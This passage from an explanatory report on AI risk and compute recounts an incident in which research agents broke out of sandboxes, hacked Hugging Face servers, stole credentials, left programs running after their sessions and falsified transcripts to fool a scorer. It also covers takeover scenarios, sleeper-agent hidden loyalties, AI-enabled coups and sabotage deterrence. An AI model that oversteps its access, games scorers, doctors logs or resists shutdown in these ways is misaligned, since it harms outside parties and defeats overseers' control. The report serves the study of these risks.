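The agents also often failed to coordinate. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Agents overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Mieczkowski and colleagues had seen conflicting changes in teams of only five agents, so it is not surprising that hundreds had the same trouble.

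### What the numbers added

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have done, even with much more time. The clearest example is how the group discovered part of the command that started the scoring. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot see what happens next. Some agents left behind small programs that reported to the board after the agents had stopped, and one of these programs revealed that part of the command. The agents that did this risked failing their own tasks and could not benefit from what the others learned.

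The number of agents may have mattered less in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found the credentials and got the first server to disclose data, and another was the first to run commands. Single agents have also completed AISI's simulated attacks, so a capable agent does not always need a group.

Sharing can still make a great difference when an attack needs several discoveries. Suppose it needs three, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one. If *n* agents share everything they find, the chance that they complete the attack is

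(1 − 0.99^*n*)^3.

| Agents | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| One agent | 1 in a million |
| 700 agents that cannot communicate | about 0.07% |
| 700 agents that share every discovery | about 99.7% |

In this example, 700 isolated agents are still almost certain to fail. The real benefit was probably smaller, because one agent made two of the main discoveries, which suggests that a single agent could do much of the work.

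The reports cannot establish how much connecting the agents contributed to what they achieved. A fair test would give the same model the same total number of tokens in one long run, in 700 isolated runs and in 700 connected ones. The investigators could not run this test because OpenAI had locked the research model away after the incident. They also could not tell how much of the cooperation helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

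### How much compute the agents used

The total number of tokens the agents used is not public, because OpenAI withheld their budgets as confidential. Most of their transcripts were many millions of tokens long. If the average were five million, the transcripts of 1,200 agents would contain about six billion tokens. This figure is only an illustration, and it counts text once even if agents processed it repeatedly.

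The evidence about how compute affected individual agents is better. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. More inference compute therefore increased the risk even with the same model. Part of the effect may come from the tasks, since agents with impossible tasks would tend to use more of their budgets.

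### What the agents wanted

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that they seemed more interested in how OpenAI would score them. The investigators used AI to analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. These agents often had several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
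| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution, so stolen answers would not have helped.

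The way OpenAI trained the research model helps to explain this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores, including cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

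The attack is therefore much stronger evidence of badly aimed training than of agents wanting power for its own sake. The agent that had managed much of the cheating appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when others found no connection with the test, although its run also ended soon afterwards. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

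Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals applies to any AI with a goal that access and resources would help to achieve, even if the AI does not want power. In this attack, a test score was such a goal. Some agents also gathered credentials and tools that had no clear use for their own tasks, because they thought the group might need them.

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This weakens the evidence about motives, because Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

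### Loss of control or poor security

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has compared it with a takeover attempt. The agents' reasoning supports taking the incident seriously, because many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

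A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent told it to.

Agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts contain such falsifications, and all of these appear to be small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found false output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but the same transcripts could also mislead a person who relied on them.

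The attack can also be read as a security failure with ordinary remedies. OpenAI had ignored warnings, given many agents access to the same service and left its monitors off during the tests. When it later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its commercial models, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell, with the largest drop more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The agents also benefited from a mistake made outside OpenAI. Willison, who files the incident under "accidental cyberattacks", quotes the chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal as saying that a customer had left a system open to anyone on the internet. The agents used that system as a base.

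OpenAI made these estimates after improving its monitors with the incident in mind, so the estimates may not apply to a different kind of attack. Some of the security flaws were also unknown until the agents found them, so routine maintenance would not have removed them.

Poor security explains why the attack succeeded, but not why hundreds of agents attempted it. OpenAI never lost the ability to shut the agents down, and it began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. But for more than a week before that, nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents had done to Hugging Face, so nobody knew to shut them down.

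### The damage

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. They obtained credentials for the company's databases, cloud services and internal messaging system. They also copied private data, including material for hacking tests, and placed some of it on public pages. One agent changed a private code collection, but the change never reached a live product.

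By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI had to rebuild the cluster, but reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Neither of the August reports estimates the financial cost.

The agents could have done much more damage. One noticed that a credential would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but decided not to use it that way because of the ethical risks. Hugging Face was lucky that the agents were looking for information. A person directing a similar group could choose a more destructive aim.

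### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model and models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report.

Agents doing high-risk work now run in more strongly isolated sandboxes, with separate layers of protection between them and the internet. OpenAI requires automatic monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. Models can now also earn credit in training for recognising an impossible task and stopping, and new training tasks teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. These training changes address the cause more directly than stronger sandboxes do, but OpenAI has not yet shown that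 models will behave as taught in situations the training did not cover.

OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause after an hour would have come in time to interrupt the agents' 13-hour spread through Hugging Face's network, but too late to stop them from sharing the company's credentials, which took 26 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

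## Scenarios in which AI systems take over

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test would score them, and did not try to take control of anything larger. Two detailed accounts describe how such a conflict could end with AI systems in charge of the world. One is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month story. The other is a series of lectures that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. Both explain why AI systems might seek power, how they could get it and why people might fail to stop them.

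### A company that loses control of its AI

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, so each does about a year's thinking every week. In November, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a single memory.

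In *AI 2027*, the Agent-4 copies speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold, although by a simple count they would do the thinking of 15 million people. The speedup is limited because OpenBrain does not have enough chips to test all their ideas.

Agent-4's harmful aims come from its training, which rewards it for completing tasks and can check its honesty only on narrow questions. It learns to value success and further AI research, and to treat OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance. Individual copies do not mind being shut down, but the group tries to survive and gain influence, much as human organisations do. *AI 2027* presents this as one hypothesis, since nobody knows what goals such systems would form.

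OpenBrain lets Agent-4 run its computer security and most of its research. Agent-4 uses this position to design Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals, and persuades the military that only its weapons can match China's. The American and Chinese governments set up special zones in which AI directs the building of robots and factories. In 2029 the two countries' AIs negotiate a peace deal that replaces them with one new system. The new system secretly inherits their aims and kills almost everyone in 2030.

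In AI 2027, people have plenty of warning. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to a newspaper. A committee of company and government representatives still votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because DeepCent is only two months behind. A second ending starts at the same decision and leaves people in control.

Another turning point is that OpenBrain's later models reason in long lists of numbers that people cannot read. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if models kept reasoning in English that mostly reflected their actual thinking, people would detect their harmful aims much more easily and the story would be more hopeful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left readable reasoning, but investigators studied it only after the attack.

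### Christiano's lectures

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the lectures, which the podcast host Rob Wiblin published, Christiano says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that even the US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

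Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes slower development will make it much lower, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government responses. He also says any number is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of comparable events to calculate from.

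His own estimates have changed quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), his one-year estimate is closer to 10% than to 1%. He also sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He had changed his mind because of AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and recent evidence that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

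According to Wiblin, Christiano explains why an AI might try to take over by arguing that training produces models that want high scores and will deceive people to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. If a task is hard enough, the surest way to get a high score may be to take control of whatever assigns the scores. The AI would then have a reason to resist anyone who might take that control back, even if it had never wanted to rule.

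AI systems could have the means to take over because of their numbers and ability. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. They could use hacking, manipulation, new weapons and robots. The number is the least doubtful part of this forecast, since all the world's AI chips in late November 2026 could have run roughly 3.5 billion instances of the small model in the earlier calculation. Whether each instance would outperform the best humans is much less certain. As evidence of rapid improvement, Christiano cites a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. Infobae reports that AI systems did less than 2% of these jobs acceptably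 a year earlier and about 40% in November, a steep rise that still leaves them failing at most of the jobs.

He gives several reasons why people might fail to intervene. Research done by AI may become too difficult for people to follow, so companies would have to rely on AI to check it. A company that paused might also lose its model to thieves, who could then continue developing it. Governments or companies that refused to use powerful AI would face rivals that did.

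Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack went through almost the same stages as a takeover attempt would. He names two that were missing: treating people as obstacles and aiming for complete control. These are large gaps. Zvi, who takes Christiano's warning seriously, suspects that many people do not believe such an incident could grow into a takeover. An AI that had secured its score might stop, or people might notice the problem in time to fix it.

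### What compute contributes to a takeover

| Step | *AI 2027* | Christiano | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Training rewards success more reliably than honesty. | Training rewards high scores, including those earned by cheating. | Small. The cause is what training rewards. |
| Superhuman ability | Hundreds of thousands of fast copies design better models. | Automated research leads to billions of superhuman systems. | Large. It supplies numbers, speed and experiments. |
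| Acting in many places | Agent-5 advises many officials and directs factories at the same time. | AI systems combine hacking, persuasion, robots and weapons. | Large. Each task needs running copies. |
| Trust | Officials follow good advice and fear China. | People rely on AI to check AI and fear falling behind. | Indirect. Fast systems produce more than people can check. |
| Survival | Agent-5 avoids open conflict until people depend on it. | Shutting the systems down is harder than it sounds. | Large. Copies need machines that people cannot switch off. |

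The takeover in the first account depends largely on trust. *AI 2027* claims that its story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials listen to Agent-5 because its advice has been useful, and a company with much less compute could earn trust in the same way.

But compute affects people's choices too. In the AI 2027 scenario, humans need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so they hand much of the checking to an older model. In the race to build better AI, DeepCent has half as much compute as OpenBrain and progresses about half as fast, but spying keeps it close enough to frighten the Americans. An AI's motives may also depend partly on compute, since OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to probe their sandboxes the longer they could work.

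### Multiplying uncertain steps

A takeover needs several things to go wrong. Suppose there are five steps, *A*₁ to *A*₅: an AI acquires harmful aims, hides them, becomes far more capable than people, gains access to what it needs and survives attempts to stop it. The probability that all five happen is

*P*(*A*₁) × *P*(*A*₂ | *A*₁) × … × *P*(*A*₅ | *A*₁, …, *A*₄),

where each factor is the probability of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If every factor is 80%, the result is about 33%. If every factor is 50%, it is about 3%. Two people can therefore disagree moderately about each step and end up ten times apart.

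It is easy to get the wrong answer by treating the steps as independent. Imagine a 50% chance that advanced AI turns out to be very hard to control, in which case each step has a 95% chance of happening. Otherwise AI is easy to control and each step has a 5% chance. Viewed separately, every step has a 50% chance, which suggests an overall risk of 3%. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.95^5 + 0.5 × 0.05^5 ≈ 39%.

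Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. If the first step has a 50% chance but alarms people enough to cut each of the other four to 20%, the overall probability is 0.08%. The cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman expects something like this, predicting in Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that security failures will give people many opportunities to learn and fight back. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him, because OpenAI strengthened its controls afterwards, but earlier warnings had not prevented the attack.

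The probability of a takeover also rises if there are many opportunities for one. Ten independent opportunities with a 3% chance each give a 26% chance of at least one takeover. For the same reason, a detailed story can be very unlikely even if some kind of takeover is not. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, says in AXRP's *50* (2026) that they wanted to make it as plausible as possible at that level of detail. A reader who doubts the 6–4 vote has a good reason to doubt this particular story, but not necessarily others in which people fail to act.

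### How the predictions have fared

The title of *AI 2027* suggests more certainty about the date than its authors had. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median estimate for an AI that could replace the best programmers another year and a half later.

In February 2026, Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, while most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 49 months and arrive in about May 2029.

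Events later in 2026 were closer to the story. *AI 2027* says that by January 2027 OpenBrain's older model, Agent-1, could double the pace of algorithmic progress. The scenario attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms, so this would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR tentatively estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast in October 2026, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1.5.

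AI 2027 bases its scenario up to 2026 largely on existing trends in compute and test results, and treats the rest as much more speculative. Accurate predictions so far would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI systems will try to take over. AI 2027 also says that the rise from a competent AI engineer to a system better than people at everything could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in its scenario.

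### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known alternative to takeover scenarios. They expect AI to change society a great deal, but over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and reorganised production, which took about forty years.

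Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. Experiences like this make organisations demand proof before they give a system more responsibility.

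Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. Modern humans are far more powerful than their ancestors because of tools, knowledge and institutions, not better brains. A very capable AI would face people who have AI tools of their own. It would also need someone to give it money, access and authority. An AI that followed instructions too literally or behaved unreliably would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor add that engineers already know many ways to limit dangerous systems, including audits, restricted permissions and automatic fail-safes.

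Slow adoption is a strong objection to the second half of *AI 2027*, in which AI-designed factories are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. To address this, the scenario has governments suspend ordinary regulations in special zones. That would remove the need for permits, but builders would still have to obtain materials and fix faulty machines.

The objection is weaker against the first half, which takes place mostly inside one company. AI developers can use their own models without waiting for the rest of society, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. A developer competing with others may also accept less proof than a hospital would. Agents can also take access that nobody gave them, as they did at Hugging Face. An AI that behaves well to gain trust is an even bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because it would do well on the small jobs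 that are supposed to expose it.

Some critics think talk of a takeover also hides who is responsible. An opinion piece in ITWeb argues that calling an AI "rogue" presents a failure of design or supervision as a machine acting on its own, though people gave it its permissions. Recognizing this helps in deciding whom to punish or what to repair, but it does not make an agent with those permissions easier to stop. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, the AI governance researcher Stephen Casper is relatively unworried about extinction and more concerned about companies using powerful AI to dominate the public.

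### Motives and the limits of language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire for control. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals that competed for status. Machines have no such history, they argued, so they would want power only if people built that desire into them. Torres's *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017) quotes a similar argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that people who fear a takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines.

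Torres replies that a machine can do harm without emotions or an urge to dominate. People who build a suburb on top of an ant colony kill the ants without hating them. The Hugging Face attack supports this reply better than the ant analogy does, because the agents did serious harm while mostly trying to understand a test. LeCun and Pinker are probably right that a machine would not seek power for the same reasons as an ambitious person. But this does not refute Christiano's argument, because he begins with a model that pursues a high score.

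Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, disagrees with LeCun about the danger. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that Hinton estimates a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years. He points to language models that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid shutdown. In the best-known case, researchers designed the test to give the model few other options, so it shows that a model can behave this way but not how often one would in ordinary use.

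LeCun also doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence at all. He says that they learn mostly from text and lack the understanding of the physical world that a child gains by watching and touching things. He has argued that they are poor planners, too, because their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of leading the answer irrecoverably astray, the chance that *n* tokens all stay on course is

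(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With an error rate of just one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 tokens would succeed less than 1% of the time.

The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Agents now run tests, detect failures and try again, which is how GPT-6.2 Astra could complete simulated attacks that typically used 73 million tokens. LeCun's argument about planning therefore now looks weak for software and mathematics, where feedback is quick. His argument about the physical world is harder to dismiss, and the robots in *AI 2027* would need to understand that world. But he thinks a different design could eventually reach human level, so even if he is right about language models, the danger may just be delayed.

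### Cutting the connections

On one view, a superintelligence would be dangerous only if people connected it to things outside its computer, such as laboratories and weapons. People already control those things and could misuse them, so a superintelligence would at first add to an existing risk. For example, if 10,000 people already had the skills to make a dangerous pathogen, one machine with the same skills would raise the number of potential makers to 10,001. Protecting the laboratories first would make sense because it would help against both people and machines.

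The comparison works only if the machine is about as dangerous as one person. But it might be much more skilled than a person, and its owner might run a million copies. Torres also points out that the machine could act through almost any electronic device, from laboratory equipment to satellites, so guarding a short list of dangerous systems would not be enough.

Keeping an AI completely disconnected would prevent a takeover, but there would be little reason to build one, because people benefit from an AI only if someone reads its answers and acts on them. Much of Agent-5's influence in *AI 2027* comes from advice, which requires only a screen and a person who believes it. Companies also earn more from agents that can use the internet and other tools. Partial isolation can fail too, as OpenAI's sandboxes did.

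### Switching off the data centres

An AI that needs a lot of compute also needs buildings, chips and electricity, which gives people an obvious way to stop it. The Colossus 2 data centre uses more power than San Diego, and Epoch AI can study it by satellite. If a company lost control of such a site, a utility could cut the power. Korman tells Shapira that people could "easily, trivially" defeat a country of Einsteins in a data centre, and that the US president could order a drone strike if the owner had lost control.

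In the *AI 2027* scenario, officials plan an emergency shutdown system for data centres in August 2027. At the end of that year, the AI system Agent-5 still avoids an open coup because people could probably shut it down, so it makes itself useful instead. *AI 2027* predicts that within a few more months, losing access to Agent-5 would feel to most senior officials like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. By the end of 2028, AI is running much of the economy and the arms industry, so a shutdown would be far more disruptive even if somebody ordered it.

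Shapira objects that he cannot find anyone at the AI companies who holds a big red button. Somebody would also have to know when to press it, and for more than a week nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Warnings may be ambiguous, as they are for OpenBrain's committee. A company that switched off its main product because of a false alarm would lose money and customers, and in a race it might also lose its lead.

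A popular model runs in many places at once, so cutting the power to one building would not stop copies in other companies' data centres. A government also could not simply switch off sites in a rival country, and thieves might have secretly taken a copy. Zvi thinks that if a model runs on the three largest cloud services and a substantial fraction of the world's AI chips, no one can protect it from a determined government.

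Escaped AI systems could also hide on smaller machines. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a research prototype of a computer virus that runs open-weight AI models on the computers it infects. This would be much harder with the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need thirteen H100 GPUs just to hold its parameters in memory, so an ordinary office computer could not run it. Escaped copies of such a model would need powerful servers, whose owners might notice the extra load or a higher electricity bill.

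A partial shutdown could still be worthwhile. If people switched off 99% of the machines running Agent-4, about 3,000 of its 300,000 copies would be left. At fifty times human speed, these could do as much thinking as 150,000 people, so Agent-4 would still be a serious opponent. But it would have lost most of the chips it needed for experiments, and it would have to hide while it looked for more.

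## Seizure of power by those who control the computers

In this case the AI systems obey, and the danger comes from the people who give the orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a head of state, a senior official or the head of an AI company could use advanced AI to take power illegally. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could do this in an established democracy.

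### People who can refuse

A ruler needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to take power in Moscow. They failed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. If machines could have done that unit's job, the plotters would not have needed its consent.

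Enough AI labour would remove people's power to check a government by refusing to work for it, but partial automation might not. A government that had automated 90% of its work could still collapse if the people doing the other 10% walked out, especially if they included the technicians who keep its data centres running. However, a government could bribe, watch or threaten a few thousand technicians more easily than several million soldiers and officials.

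### Systems openly loyal to one leader

A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that put his orders above the law. The replacement might begin legally, on the grounds that AI systems cost less or that a rival country already uses them. By the time he gave an illegal order, few people would be left who could disobey it.

Legislators could anticipate this and require military and government AI to refuse illegal orders, as people in those jobs used to. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised system could not control everything.

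Physical force is harder to automate than office work. Software can draft orders and read intercepted messages, but it can't guard a building. A leader who wanted to do without soldiers would therefore need many robots, and making them would take factories and time as well as computing power.

### Hidden loyalties

The head of an AI company could have a model trained to behave normally in tests but obey him at a critical moment. If an army later used that model to control its weapons, he could take over forces he had never commanded.

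In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this simple hidden behaviour. A hidden loyalty would be harder to build, because the model would have to recognise its master's interests in many situations without revealing the loyalty. Behaviour triggered by a secret password would be simpler to build, but anyone who learned the password could use it.

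Today, a plot to train a hidden loyalty into a model would probably involve several engineers, any of whom could expose it. That protection weakens as AI does more of the research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, with people supervising. If AI did all of it, one executive might be able to order the training without telling any other person, and a model with a hidden loyalty could train the same loyalty into its successor.

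Adding a hidden loyalty to a model might take little compute. Compute contributes more to the risk by limiting who can train frontier models. Training them is so expensive that few companies can do it, so many ministries, banks and armies may depend on the same few models. Davidson and colleagues recommend that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties.

### Exclusive access to the strongest models

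A small group could also gain power by keeping the best AI for itself. Company leaders already have access to unreleased models, such as the three that METR studied at Anthropic and the one OpenAI used to prove its Navier–Stokes result. Davidson and colleagues worry about a much larger gap, in which a few people have superhuman help with weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking while their opponents do not. They recommend giving several parties access to the strongest systems.

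This route depends most directly on compute, because an owner can move the same chips from one kind of work to another. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By Milkweed's estimate, one H100 does the work of two experts. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could replace about 3.5 million people on tasks that models can already do, which is more than the US federal government's civilian workforce. The owner of that many chips could use most of them for AI research for a month and then to search for weaknesses in computer networks.

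Persuasion needs less computing power. One per cent of those chips could run about a million instances of the small model from the earlier calculation. At 50 tokens a second each, they could write over 4 trillion tokens a day, enough to send every adult in the United States 10,000 tokens of personal messages. Most people would ignore them, so the number of messages is a poor guide to how many votes they would change.

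Anyone who used AI to stage a coup would also have to trust it. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that this would make it easier for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotter could not easily use other people to keep the systems under control.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 25% of the world's AI compute. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Epoch AI does not count smuggled chips or computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, but doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap.

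The United States may not keep such a large lead. The Carnegie Endowment warns that limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition are increasingly holding it back, while China is trying to catch up and Gulf states are using their energy and capital to attract developers.

The companies that own the chips often don't develop the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers used in December 2025. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold.

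| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3% |

The five together used about 30%. Much of the rest runs other companies' models and products such as search and advertising. But Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* suggests that the leading developers' share could grow much larger within a few years. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

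OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, which gives the companies that own it some power over them. If the head of OpenAI attempted a coup, Microsoft or Oracle could switch off the machines OpenAI rents, provided they found out in time. No outside company has this power over most of Google's compute, because Google's parent company owns the chips. The parent company also develops the models and sells services that billions of people use.

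### Sabotage between rival states

Concentrated compute can also make rival governments afraid of one another. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state threatened by a rival's AI project to prepare to sabotage it. The state might secretly corrupt a training run, attack the project's computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If each side knows that the other will do this, neither should try to get far ahead. The three writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, so that a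 small act of sabotage does not start a war by mistake.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on the size of the punishment. Suppose dominance is worth *V* to a state, failed racing costs it *S*, and rivals have a probability *q* of stopping it. Racing is worthwhile if

(1 − *q*) × *V* > *q* × *S*, or *q* < *V* / (*V* + *S*).

The losses in a nuclear war would be so great that even a small risk of one deters states. If a state would lose 99 times what it could gain, a 1% chance of that loss is enough. But a state that loses a few data centres can build more. If dominance is worth nine times what it would lose, racing makes sense unless its rivals have at least a 90% chance of stopping it. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no side can do better by changing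 only its own strategy, and that the uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely.

Either side may also be unable to carry out the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could hit the necessary targets without nuclear weapons.

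The number of targets supports this criticism, since even Colossus 2 had only about 2.5% of the world's AI compute in late November 2026. Destroyed chips can also be replaced. If a country's stock of chips had been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, deliveries continued on schedule and it had somewhere to install them, it would return to its old level about four months after losing half its compute, or about six and a half months after losing nine-tenths. An attacker would have to strike repeatedly or hit the chip factories too.

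States would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that MAIM requires them to observe one another's progress, which is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment but not a better algorithm. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could only narrow its estimate of the company's acceleration to between 1.3 and 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

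The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that proposals to stop dangerous AI projects by force assume that outsiders can detect some level of progress early enough for an attack to prevent superintelligence. If AI began to improve very quickly, the time between detection and superintelligence might be too short for a government to act.

Better technology could weaken deterrence further. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), more efficient algorithms and training spread across many sites will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for progress at the frontier. If projects also became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and using them could lead to nuclear war. Mutual deterrence would still have an advantage over an open race, according to the paper, because it would slow both sides.

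*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats more stable. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, even if the critics are right that sabotage would not reliably stop a race. A government that thinks its survival is at stake may attack with poor information and little chance of success.

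### How quickly others catch up

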